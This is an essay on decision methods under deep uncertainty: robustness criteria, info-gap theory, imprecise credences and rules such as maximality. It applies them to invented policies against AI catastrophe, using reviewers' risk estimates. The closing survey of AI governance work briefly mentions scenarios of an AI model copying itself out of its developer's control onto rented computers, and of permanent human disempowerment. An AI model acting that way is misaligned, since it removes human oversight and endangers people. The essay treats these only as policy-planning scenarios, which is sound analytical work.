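Removing one future can reverse the ranking by worst loss. Without the future in which the risk is 44% and the heavy policy backfires, that policy's worst loss falls from 49.4 to 23 and its rank moves from last to first.

Adding a future can do the same. Suppose catastrophe is certain in one future whatever anyone does. Doing nothing then loses 100, the light policy 100.01 and the heavy policy 101. Doing nothing has the smallest worst loss because each policy adds its own loss to the 100 from the catastrophe. Regret in this future is at most 1 for any policy, so the heavy policy still has the smallest worst regret.

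Worst regret is sensitive to a different change. If both futures with a 44% risk are removed, the worst regrets are 1.5 for doing nothing, 1.01 for the light policy and 1.99 for the heavy policy, which falls from first place to last. More generally, if the highest risk considered is P, and P is at least a few per cent, the worst regrets are

light policy: 0.4P − 0.99

heavy policy: 0.2P + 0.99

The two are equal when P is 9.9. The heavy policy therefore has the smaller worst regret only if the analysis includes a future with a risk above 9.9%, no matter how many lower-risk futures it also includes.

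Among Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, Levinstein, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares each gave credences that multiply to more than 9.9%. Including any one of the four favours the heavy policy over the light one, so adding Soares's 77% changes nothing if Kokotajlo's 44% is already included.

Under equal weighting, the average risk across the futures has to exceed the same threshold. The average of 0.2%, 5% and 44% is 16.4%. If an analyst adds risks of 1%, 2% and 3%, the average falls to 9.2% and the light policy wins. The analyst might add these values just to make the grid finer at the low end, without meaning to change the advice.

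### Who decides which futures count

Someone has to decide which futures to consider, and that decision is hard to separate from a judgement of probability. As with scenario discovery, widening or narrowing the ranges changes the share of futures in which a policy succeeds.

An analyst who models more uncertain inputs will tend to find more extreme futures. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, by Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), considers inputs that vary independently along a bell curve. With 15 of them, there is about an even chance that at least one is more than two standard deviations from its average. If each of Carlsmith's six premises could take three values, there would be 729 combinations, and only one would have all six premises at their highest values. A ranking by worst loss could depend entirely on that combination.

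One possible remedy is to ignore the most extreme results. For example, a planner could compare policies by the level of regret that each exceeds in only 10% of futures. But this counts every future equally, so the analyst can still influence the result by adding more futures of one kind.

Measurements and physical limits rule out some futures for water systems, but people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about which futures are plausible. Including every future that any informed person defends can let the most worried person determine a worst-case ranking. Requiring broad agreement, however, may exclude the danger that the planner most needs to consider. None of the robustness criteria can determine which futures to include, because they all start from a completed list.

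A more useful approach is to let people with different views propose futures and then show which futures change the ranking. In this example, they could discuss whether a risk above 9.9% is credible enough to influence the decision. They might still disagree, but they would know that whether the risk is 20% or 40% doesn't affect the ranking by worst regret.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, doesn't require planners to choose the full range of futures in advance. They start with a best estimate and a loss they could tolerate, then ask how wrong the estimate could be before a policy exceeds that loss:

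robustness of a policy = the largest h for which its loss stays tolerable in every future within distance h of the estimate

The most robust policy ranks first. Suppose the estimated risk is 5%, the heavy policy is expected to halve it, and the largest tolerable loss is 10. If only the risk is uncertain, doing nothing remains tolerable up to a risk of 10%, the light policy up to 11.1%, and the heavy policy up to 18%, so the heavy policy ranks first.

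The heavy policy's effect is also uncertain. Suppose the share of the risk it leaves behind could exceed its estimate by the same percentage as the risk. The policy's loss then becomes intolerable once both are about 90% higher than estimated. If the light policy's effect is known, its loss stays tolerable until the risk is 122% higher, so the light policy now ranks first. If the heavy policy's effect could be wrong by only a quarter as much as the risk, its loss stays tolerable until the risk is 158% higher, and it ranks first again. The ranking depends on how quickly uncertainty about one input grows compared with uncertainty about another. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) raise this as a problem with info-gap methods that expand the uncertainty in every input at the same rate.

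Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, objects that the theory covers only futures near the chosen estimate. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), he calls the futures too far from the estimate to affect the result "No Man's Land". In the example with equal doubt about both inputs, the comparison ends at a risk of about 11%, so the heavy policy would get the same score whether it was excellent or terrible at 44%. If a planner started from 44%, none of the policies would meet the target even if that estimate were exactly right.

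Defenders of info-gap theory reply that it puts no fixed limit on how wrong the estimate can be. Its analysis covers ever larger regions, usually without an outer boundary. A defence that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) adds that planners often don't know the worst case, and may not want to design for it even when they do. He answers that the robustness calculation is itself a special case of worst-case analysis. In a review of a book on deep uncertainty, Sniedovich (2022) was still making objections he first wrote down in 2006.

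The defenders are right that planning for the worst imaginable future can give poor advice, as the example of certain catastrophe shows. But their reply doesn't remove the problem with the estimate, because the score depends only on the distance to the first failure, even if the regions have no outer boundary.

Info-gap is most convincing when people trust the estimate or when only one input is in doubt. In the first version of the example, the heavy policy meets the target at every level of risk where the light policy does, and at some higher levels too, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities. This no longer holds in general when both inputs are uncertain. Credible estimates of AI risk range from below 1% to above 40%, so a method that starts from one of them leaves much of the disagreement unexamined. McPhail and colleagues also consider info-gap unsuitable for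 deep uncertainty and leave it out of their comparisons.

### How often the criteria disagree in water planning

Researchers have compared many of these criteria on more realistic plans. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) examined drought plans for the Research Triangle in North Carolina that combined limits on water use, transfers between utilities, savings and insurance. Different definitions of robustness led to substantially different plans, although two criteria based on regret tended to agree.

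The utilities wanted at least 99% reliability, water restrictions in fewer than 20% of years, and a limit on worst-case financial losses. *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) reports that only one criterion led to a plan that met all three requirements. That criterion, a form of satisficing, counted the futures in which a plan met several targets at once. It had an advantage because its targets came from the utilities' requirements. The other criteria's failure is more informative, because it shows that a plan can have low regret and still be unacceptable to the people who have to use it.

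In 2016, Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti compared robustness criteria for operating Lake Como in Italy, where storing more water for irrigation increases the risk of floods. They found that wrong assumptions about an operator's attitude to risk could lead analysts to underestimate how well the lake's operation would perform.

McPhail and colleagues included the Lake Como policies in a broader comparison of robustness criteria. They also examined 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply over 125 futures, and 11 flood plans for the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine, over 3,000 futures. They checked whether two criteria ranked each possible pair of plans the same way. The table shows how often some of the criteria agreed.

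| Criteria compared | Adelaide, water supply | Lake Como, flooding | Lake Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result and worst regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst result and equal weighting | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst regret and equal weighting | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst result and best result | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

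Outside Adelaide, the worst-result and worst-regret criteria usually ranked plans similarly. In Adelaide, many plans had a reliability of 0% in the worst future, meaning that supply fell short of demand every year. Ranking by worst result left these plans tied, while other criteria could still separate them. The low figures for Adelaide are therefore partly due to ties rather than reversals in ranking. An AI policy analysis that includes a future where every policy fails would have the same problem.

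The rates of agreement can also understate how much the choice of criterion matters. The 19 policies for Lake Como form 171 pairs, so two criteria that agree on 90% of them still rank about 17 pairs differently, and those pairs could include the best policy. In the AI illustration, worst loss and worst regret agree on only one of the three pairs, both ranking the light policy above doing nothing.

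McPhail and colleagues traced differences in ranking to three choices: whether a criterion uses actual results, regrets or success at meeting a target; whether it includes all futures or only some; and how it combines the results. The third choice mattered most in their cases. For example, criteria that measured the shape of the spread of results often ranked policies differently from criteria that measured how good the results were. If one policy beats another in every future, the usual criteria generally rank it higher. Rankings can differ when each policy is better in some futures, as with the light and heavy AI policies.

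They advise matching the criterion to the decision. Satisficing suits a firm requirement, such as supplying enough water, while regret suits a planner worried about spending too much on unnecessary projects. They also suggest giving more weight to bad futures when failure would be severe. That advice doesn't settle the AI example, because catastrophe is severe under any of the policies and the heavy policy can either prevent it or make it more likely.

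### Changing the futures or the plans

*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the choice of futures matters, using a simplified model of a town that pollutes a lake and 4,611 plans for controlling the pollution. Some sets of futures covered the possibilities evenly, while others clustered around a few points or ran from the best conditions to the worst. Changing the set often changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10%, but usually had little effect on how the plans ranked, because their scores tended to rise or fall together.

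This is reassuring for the lake model, but the researchers warn that the results may not apply elsewhere. They cite an earlier airport planning study in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but lost to it over a wide range. The AI illustration is more like the airport study, since widening the range of risk past 9.9% reverses the ranking by worst regret.

In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Sangiorgio and Castelletti (2025) jointly examined robustness criteria, futures and methods of designing plans for two real water systems. Analysts often design the best plan for each future separately and then score those plans across all the futures, but they can instead search directly for the plan with the best robustness score. Sangiorgio and Castelletti found that the choice between these methods could greatly affect the results when the futures varied widely,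 depending on the criterion.

*How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) compares five robustness criteria on European energy policy and recommends using more than one. For example, reporting a policy's average result separately from the spread of its results shows how much average performance a planner would give up for greater consistency. Using several criteria can show what a better policy would need to do, though it doesn't settle which policy to choose when the criteria rank the policies differently.

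Herman and colleagues recommend searching for new plans as well as scoring those already on the list. In the AI illustration, much of the disagreement comes from not knowing whether the heavy policy will backfire. Suppose a trial that adds 0.1 to the loss could reliably find out, and the planner then adopted the heavy policy if it worked and the light one if it didn't. This plan's worst loss would be 39.71, almost as low as the light policy's, and the worst regret would fall to 1.01. Its average loss would be 12.1, lower than for any of the original policies, and it would match the best of them on both satisficing targets. These results depend on the trial being reliable, and a small trial might miss a problem that appears only when every developer has to follow the policy.

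## Choosing with sets of probabilities instead of one

Ranking policies by worst loss or worst regret ignores any opinion about which futures are more likely, while maximising expected utility requires an exact probability for each one. Many people have some opinion about likelihood but no exact probabilities. A planner might be sure that the risk of an AI catastrophe is neither zero nor 90%, but unable to justify choosing 5% over 2% or 10%. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it with a credal set, a collection of probability functions that each give every claim an exact probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion and together represent one person's beliefs.

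A puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 gives one reason to use sets of probabilities. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Someone who maximises expected winnings with a single probability for each colour could not have both preferences, because the first requires the probability of blue to be below one third and the second requires it to be above. Someone whose credence in blue ranges from zero to two thirds could make both choices to avoid unknown odds.

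With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values:

lower expectation = the smallest expected value under any probability function in the set

upper expectation = the largest expected value under any probability function in the set

If the probability of heads is between 28% and 70%, for example, a bet that pays £4 on heads has a lower expectation of £1.12 and an upper expectation of £2.80.

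### From ranges for the premises to a range for the total

If each conditional credence in the six-step argument can vary separately, the lowest total is the product of the six lowest credences and the highest total is the product of the six highest. Ten complete sets of answers remain without Thorstad's. Taking the lowest and highest answer to each premise gives

lowest: 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.004%

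highest: 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 54%

These totals lie outside the range given by the ten individual sets of answers, whose credences multiply to between 0.2% (the superforecasters) and 44% (Kokotajlo).

Mixing answers this way is always mathematically consistent, because any six conditional probabilities can be multiplied. It is reasonable when doubts about different premises have separate causes. For example, someone could combine Aschenbrenner's 25% for timelines with Kokotajlo's 98% for catastrophe, since the arrival date of APS systems has little to do with what makes a future good.

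The lowest total is harder to defend. It combines Anonymous 1's 10% for high-impact failures with the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment. Anonymous 1 expected people to correct dangerous systems early. If AI did a trillion dollars of damage anyway, early correction would have failed, which is a reason to be less optimistic about what comes next. Anonymous 1 put disempowerment at 90%. The range from 0.2% to 44% is therefore a better summary of what these respondents believe, and the calculations below use it unless otherwise noted.

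The range would be much less informative if the credences weren't conditional. For two claims with known probabilities and an unknown connection, the probability that both are true can lie anywhere between these limits:

the larger of 0 and P(A) + P(B) − 1

the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The same reasoning extends to six claims. If Carlsmith's six figures were unconditional, they would be compatible with any total from 0% to 40%.

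Some philosophers, following Isaac Levi, also want a credal set to contain every weighted average of its members. This wouldn't widen the range for the total, but it could add opinions that nobody holds. Suppose two people each think two claims are independent. One gives each claim a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their probability functions gives each claim a probability of 1/2 and a probability of 5/18 that both are true, although independence would require 1/4. Under the average, the claims are therefore dependent, which both people deny.

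### Three decision rules

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several ways to choose when probabilities are imprecise. Three of them matter here:

- **The worst-expectation rule**, which specialists call Γ-maximin, selects the option with the highest lower expectation.
- **Maximality** rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set.
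- **E-admissibility**, which Levi proposed, keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability function in the set.

Troffaes applies the rules to six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. The table adds the range of expected gains for each bet.

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Maximality | E-admissibility |
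|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Keeps | Rejects |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Rejects | Rejects |

The worst-expectation rule selects bet 5, which pays the same either way. But bet 5 isn't the best bet at any probability of heads, because bet 2 is better when that probability is below about 41% and bet 3 is better when it is above 35%. Maximality keeps bet 5 because neither of these bets beats it across the whole range. E-admissibility rejects it because at least one of them beats it at every probability in the range.

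The rules agree on simpler cases. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three reject an option if another has greater expected utility under every probability function in the set. If the set contains only one, all three reduce to maximising expected utility.

### Applying the rules to the AI policies

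A catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. The invented light policy brings a loss of 0.01 and removes a tenth of the risk. The heavy policy brings a loss of 1 and halves the risk, assuming for now that it works. Troffaes assumes that a decision doesn't affect the probabilities in the credal set, but AI policies are meant to change the risk, so p here is the percentage risk if nobody acts.

The light policy has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when the risk is above 0.1% (0.1p > 0.01). The heavy policy does better than the light one when the risk is above 2.475% (0.4p > 0.99).

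Every risk from 0.2% to 44% is above the first threshold, so maximality and E-admissibility both rule out doing nothing. The second threshold lies inside the range, so both rules allow either the light policy or the heavy one. The worst-expectation rule selects the heavy policy because its highest expected loss is 23, compared with 39.61 for the light policy, both at a risk of 44%.

The case against doing nothing is fragile. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% and the 0.004% that results from mixing the lowest answers are both far below 0.1%. If the credal set includes either figure, maximality and E-admissibility permit doing nothing. Doubt about whether the light policy would work can also make doing nothing permissible. At a risk of 0.2%, the policy's expected benefit covers its cost only if it has at least a 50% chance of working. A planner who takes seriously both a 0.2% risk and a 60% chance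 that the policy achieves nothing therefore cannot reject doing nothing.

Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree. Suppose a fourth invented policy, the middle policy, costs 0.6 and removes 30% of the risk. It beats the light policy only when the risk is above 2.95%, and the heavy policy only when the risk is below 2%, so it is never the best of the three. E-admissibility rejects it, but maximality keeps it because no single alternative is always better.

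Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, recognises this as a drawback of maximality but points out that E-admissibility has a different problem. It would permit the middle policy when the only alternative is the light policy or the heavy policy, but reject it when both are available. Its verdicts therefore can't come from a fixed set of preferences between pairs of policies. The choice of rule matters in practice because compromise policies are often like the middle policy. Someone who wants a policy to be best on at least one credible view should use E-admissibility, while someone who values avoiding large errors in either direction has reason to keep the middle policy.

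### How to set the boundaries

Credal sets are supposed to avoid false precision, but a range from 0.2% to 44% has two precise ends. A critic can ask why the planner should trust those two numbers more than a single estimate of 5%. A set of possible ranges would raise the same question.

There is no accepted formula for how wide a set of probabilities should be. The philosopher Roger White discusses one proposal, that a credence should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open. James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, gave a counterexample. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards black has a partner equally biased towards grey. The chosen coin might have almost any bias, but the symmetry of the urn justifies a credence of exactly 50% that it will land grey.

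The ends of the range in the AI example have a weaker basis than that, because they come from the ten sets of answers that happened to be complete. A different group of reviewers would have produced a different range. This is acceptable for a group that wants to represent its own disagreement. An individual planner should widen or narrow the range according to the evidence, without assuming that every reviewer is credible or that the reviewers cover every credible view.

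One reply is to make membership of the set a matter of degree, so that 5% belongs fully, 40% belongs partly, and the set has no sharp edge. Lyon (2017) develops a model based on vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more practical reply, that a model of belief needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. In the AI example, it doesn't matter whether the lower end is 0.2% or 0.15%, because both are above the 0.1% threshold. A planner has to decide only whether risks below 0.1% are credible, although people who disagree about Thorstad's estimate will find even that difficult.

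### Learning from evidence

When a person with a credal set learns something, every probability function in the set changes by the usual rule. For each one,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an observation is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. After that observation, a range of probabilities for catastrophe from 0.2% to 44% becomes about 1% to 80%. But a range from 0% to 100% stays the same after any such observation, because probabilities of zero and one don't change and the probabilities between them still fill the whole range. Someone who begins in complete ignorance therefore seems unable to learn.

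Peter Walley, who developed much of the mathematics of imprecise probability, accepted this result as a consequence of starting with a trivial state of belief, but noted that ranges slightly narrower than 0% to 100% can lead to reasonable conclusions. A narrower range helps less when its ends are still extreme. If the range runs from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's 77%, even evidence that is a thousand times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not would raise the lower end only to about 0.02%, and the light policy would still not be clearly better than doing nothing.

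Another reply is to remove probability functions that gave very low probabilities to events that later happened. A planner could use this rule to drop views that made today's AI progress look almost impossible. But a forecaster who was wrong about AI progress in mathematics might still be right about whether people could regain control of an AI system. Removing that forecaster's whole view would discard the opinion about control because of the error about mathematics.

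Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities. White imagines a fair coin and a claim about which someone knows nothing. A friend who knows whether the claim is true writes the claim on one side of the coin and its denial on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The friend hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, which lands with the claim facing up. The coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the person's credence in heads must now equal their credence in the claim. If their credence in the claim ranges from 10% to 80%, their credence in heads goes from exactly 50% to that same range. If the denial had landed facing up, the range would have been 20% to 90%, so the toss was certain to widen their credence in heads.

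This happens because the toss has made a question with known odds depend on one with unknown odds. Research on AI could have the same effect. If a test result bears on disempowerment only through a disputed assumption about how future systems behave, planners could end up less certain than before. They could also have a reason to avoid information. The worst-expectation rule sometimes requires a person to pay not to learn something. In the same cases, maximality permits this but doesn't require it.

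### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain ranges from 10% to 80%. They know that they will receive two offers in quick succession, without learning anything about the weather in between:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
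- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. On its own, bet A is worth taking only if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B only if it is above 40%. Under maximality or E-admissibility, the person may refuse either bet when considering it alone, and could therefore refuse both. Elga considers this irrational because it gives up a certain $5. Someone with a single probability would take at least one of the bets, since every probability is below 60%, above 40%, or both.

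Elga considers several ways to repair the rules. One is to bet according to the middle of the range, 45%, but then the evidence would determine exact betting odds, which advocates of imprecision deny. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows the range to between 60% and 80%, so that bet B becomes attractive. But then a person's opinion about rain would change because of what they chose to do, and by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat could make them confident that it will rain.

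A third repair forbids refusing both bets in sequence, or requires following a plan to take at least one. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from bet B whether or not they have refused bet A, so their earlier decision shouldn't affect what rationality requires of them now.

Critics, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014), found a rule that Elga had overlooked. A person who uses the worst-expectation rule and thinks ahead will see that accepting bet A would lead them to accept bet B as well, for a certain gain of $5. They will also see that refusing bet A would lead them to refuse bet B, because the worst expected result of bet B alone is a loss of $7.50. They therefore accept both bets. Elga acknowledged the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Seamus Bradley and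 Katie Steele reply instead that a rule can be reasonable even if it merely permits someone to refuse both bets.

The first reply refutes the claim that no rule can work, but it depends on the worst-expectation rule. Mogensen objects that this rule requires people to act as if the most pessimistic expected value for each option were correct. Such pessimism might be rationally permissible, but it is hard to see why it would be required.

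Elga's example also gives planners who use maximality a reason to consider related decisions together. Suppose one research programme helps only if alignment is difficult and another only if it is easy, and funding both guarantees a net benefit. If separate committees each considered one programme, both could reasonably decline to fund it. A single committee that compared all the combinations would rule out leaving both unfunded.

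### When every option is permissible

A permissive rule may give people no guidance when credal sets are wide. Mogensen illustrates this with two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets that save children's lives, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation seems much better for someone who wants to do the most good.

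But saving lives also affects population, economic growth, technology and the environment. Researchers disagree about whether preventing child deaths increases or reduces population, and about whether a larger population would be good overall. These effects could slightly change the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering this chance by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. A tiny, unpredictable effect on extinction risk could therefore outweigh all the visible benefits. If donating to Make-A-Wish has higher expected value under even one probability function in the credal set, maximality doesn't require preferring bed nets.

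Mogensen thinks efforts to reduce extinction risk directly, including risk from AI, also face the problem, because there is little good evidence that they work. For example, the light policy's benefit at a risk of 0.2% is so small that a slight chance of serious unintended harm could cancel it.

Defenders of imprecise credences reply that if the evidence favours neither option, a decision theory shouldn't create a preference. That is a fair description of severe doubt, but it doesn't help an official who must approve or reject a budget. The official can still choose among the permitted options on other grounds, such as fairness, public support or how easy the decision is to reverse.

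A more direct reply questions the width of the set. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove that a rational person's credences must be so spread out, and relies largely on intuition. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum post, adds that Mogensen doesn't directly argue that maximality is better than trusting an informal judgement. Mogensen concludes only that nobody can rule out maximality, because other rules also have serious faults, and that people should be wary of priorities that conflict with it.

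### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

A planner can use different ranges of probabilities for different decisions. The decision theorist Brian Hill proposes a series of ranges, each containing the previous one. The planner has little confidence in the narrowest range and much more in the widest. A small decision requires only modest confidence, so a narrow range is enough. As the stakes rise, the planner has to use a wider range. The planner then applies a rule such as maximality to the chosen range. Richard Bradley and Casey Helgeson helped to apply Hill's work to climate policy.

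Helgeson classes Hill's models among those that add structure to a set of probabilities. The approach suits climate reports because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already describes uncertainty on two scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence.

The table applies this to the AI policies using maximality. The confidence levels and the two narrower ranges are invented. The widest range runs from Thorstad's total to Soares's.

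| Confidence required | Range for the risk | Light policy or nothing | Light policy or heavy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% to 8% | Light | Heavy |
| Medium | 0.5% to 20% | Light | No verdict |
| High | 0.00002% to 77% | No verdict | No verdict |

A planner might require medium confidence for the light policy because it is cheap, and high confidence for the heavy policy because it costs a hundred times as much. The light policy would then be justified even though Thorstad's estimate remains possible. This result is attractive because it would be strange to reject a very cheap precaution because of one extremely low estimate.

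This result depends on measuring the stakes by the cost of the policy. If the planner measures them by the worst possible outcome of the choice, deciding against the light policy is also high-stakes, because it could end in catastrophe. The planner must then use the widest range for both comparisons and can't settle either. The approach therefore needs a separate argument about which losses count as stakes, and people who disagree about AI risk may disagree about that too.

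### Robust satisficing and hidden probabilities

Users of RDM often recommend policies that perform acceptably across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine this idea, which they call robust satisficing. (Thorstad is the reviewer whose estimate was the lowest.) In one version they consider, a planner chooses the policy whose expected result is acceptable under the largest share of the credal set.

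They find robust satisficing appealing because of what other rules leave out. Under E-admissibility or maximality, a single probability function can make a policy permissible even if all the others count against it. Under the worst-expectation rule, one extreme function can settle the choice. If two policies do equally well at the extremes but one does much better in between, that rule treats them as equally good, while robust satisficing would favour the one that does better in between.

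However, a planner needs some way to measure a "share" of the set, and this can bring probabilities back in. The heavy policy has the lowest expected loss across about 95% of the wider range (0.004% to 54%) if the planner counts each percentage point equally, but only about 32% if the planner counts each doubling of the risk equally. Neither scale is neutral, and choosing one looks a lot like deciding which risks are more likely. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, argued that a person who assigns probabilities to different probability estimates can average them into a single probability.

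Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible defence that probabilities apply to a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. If the evidence supports only an imprecise credence, none of the functions in the credal set is the correct one, so measuring a share of them doesn't give a probability. They doubt that this will persuade everyone. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The defence fails for the more common form of RDM, which counts futures instead of probability functions, because exactly one future will happen.

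In the simplest AI example, the planner can avoid the problem. Suppose an expected loss of at most 4 is acceptable. The light policy meets this target at any risk up to about 4.4%, and the heavy policy at any risk up to 6%. The heavy policy therefore succeeds wherever the light policy does, so its share of the set is at least as large on any scale. If the heavy policy might backfire, this no longer holds, and the planner again has to decide how much weight to give different parts of the set.

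Mogensen and Thorstad then ask why a planner should count how often each policy is acceptable instead of how often it is best. They compare the probability functions to voters. Counting how often a policy is best resembles plurality voting, where each person votes for one candidate, while counting how often it is acceptable resembles approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like.

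Plurality voting can split support between similar options. If the ten sets of answers are treated as voters, six favor the heavy policy and four the light policy, so the heavy policy wins. But if a second heavy policy is added that costs 1.3 and removes 53% of the risk, three of the six switch to it, and the light policy wins with four votes. With approval voting and a maximum acceptable loss of 4, each heavy policy gets six votes and the light policy gets five, so adding the second heavy policy doesn't help the light one. This matters because analysts can divide almost any policy into slightly different versions.

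This protection requires a fixed target. RDM studies usually define acceptable performance by regret, which depends on the other policies available, so adding a policy can still change how the others rank. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute standard, particularly for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it and nobody had reason to regret their choice of policy.

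Their argument shows that satisficing has an advantage over counting how often each policy is best, but not that it is the best rule. They acknowledge that other voting methods might do better without any threshold for acceptable results. They also can't appeal to experience, because nobody has yet observed the long-run effects of policies chosen this way.

### The case for a single number

The philosopher John Broome accepts that evidence about climate change doesn't determine exact probabilities. He still advises using expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values". He reasons that a person has to act in the end, and that expected value theory has stronger foundations than competing rules.

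Someone who follows this advice can still distinguish strong evidence from weak by how much a new observation would change their probability. They might give a 50% probability of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in half of 100 tosses and to a coin that nobody has tossed. If they started with every possible bias equally likely, a head on the next toss would raise their probability to only 50.5% for the first coin but to 67% for the second.

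Single numbers are also easier to check. Forecasting contests use scoring rules that give people the best expected score when they report their real credence. Mathematicians have proved that no rule that gives a single numerical score can do this for imprecise forecasts. An organisation that lets its forecasters give wide ranges will find it harder to learn whose judgement to trust.

A single number also makes the AI policies easier to rank. The average of the ten products is 10.6%, well above 2.475%, so a planner who gives the ten views equal weight should choose the heavy policy if it is sure to work. It is still the best choice if its chance of backfiring is below about 51%. A planner who considers only the superforecasters' 0.2% and Kokotajlo's 44% should also prefer a heavy policy that is sure to work if they give Kokotajlo's figure more than about 5% of the weight.

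Critics answer that a policy chosen for one best guess could do very badly under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Averaging reduces this danger by giving the other estimates some weight, but the planner still has to justify the weights. In this example, a planner who can justify giving the high estimate more than 5% of the weight has a reason to choose the heavy policy, even though maximality doesn't settle the choice.

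## What AI governance studies have done with deep uncertainty methods

No published study appears to have run a full RDM analysis of policies against AI catastrophe. So far, researchers have recommended the approach, ranked options using their own ratings, or built models that vary a few assumptions. In response to this gap, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes software to help policy institutes run full analyses.

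### Recommendations

One of the more detailed proposals, a 2023 series of forum posts, suggests simulating governments, companies and users as separate agents that follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would run the simulation under tens of thousands of sets of assumptions and pick out the futures with bad results. A search program would look for packages of policies that do well in those futures, and the analysts would then test the packages on a much larger set of futures. The series sketches how this might work for existential risk but doesn't build the simulation or provide equations for how a policy changes the outcome, which are the hardest part to write.

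Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends RDM for a narrower problem. AI companies' safety policies name dangerous capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, but they concentrate on prevention and have no explicit triggers for cases such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for such scenarios, stating what would make them act and what they would do. One reason is that in experiments with climate games, players who don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies stop contributing to prevention because they no longer expect others to contribute. The registry could supply triggers for an adaptive plan, but Mengesha doesn't use simulations to test whether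 the filed plans would work together.

The newest recommendation is a short guide for policymakers that three researchers developed with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) presented it in December in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, on the OECD's AI policy site. The guide advises governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and preserve the ability to adapt, instead of focusing only on predicting probabilities and impacts. This is sensible for harms that a society can survive, but less helpful against permanent disempowerment, after which people could no longer adapt. A government with a limited budget would still have to decide which vulnerabilities to reduce first.

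Two other works differ on how useful probabilities can be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to organise scenarios instead of treating them as point estimates, and adds that tools designed for hard scenarios often work in easier ones too. A good emergency plan does, but the invented heavy policy would waste most of its cost if the risk was low. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from the deeper problem that nobody can list all the outcomes that need probabilities, and proposes alternating between imagining catastrophes and estimating their losses and probabilities. This could reveal missing routes to catastrophe, although nobody could know when the list was complete.

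### A pilot that ranked options

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, went further and ranked options. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis, such as shutting down a model that had copied itself to rented computers.

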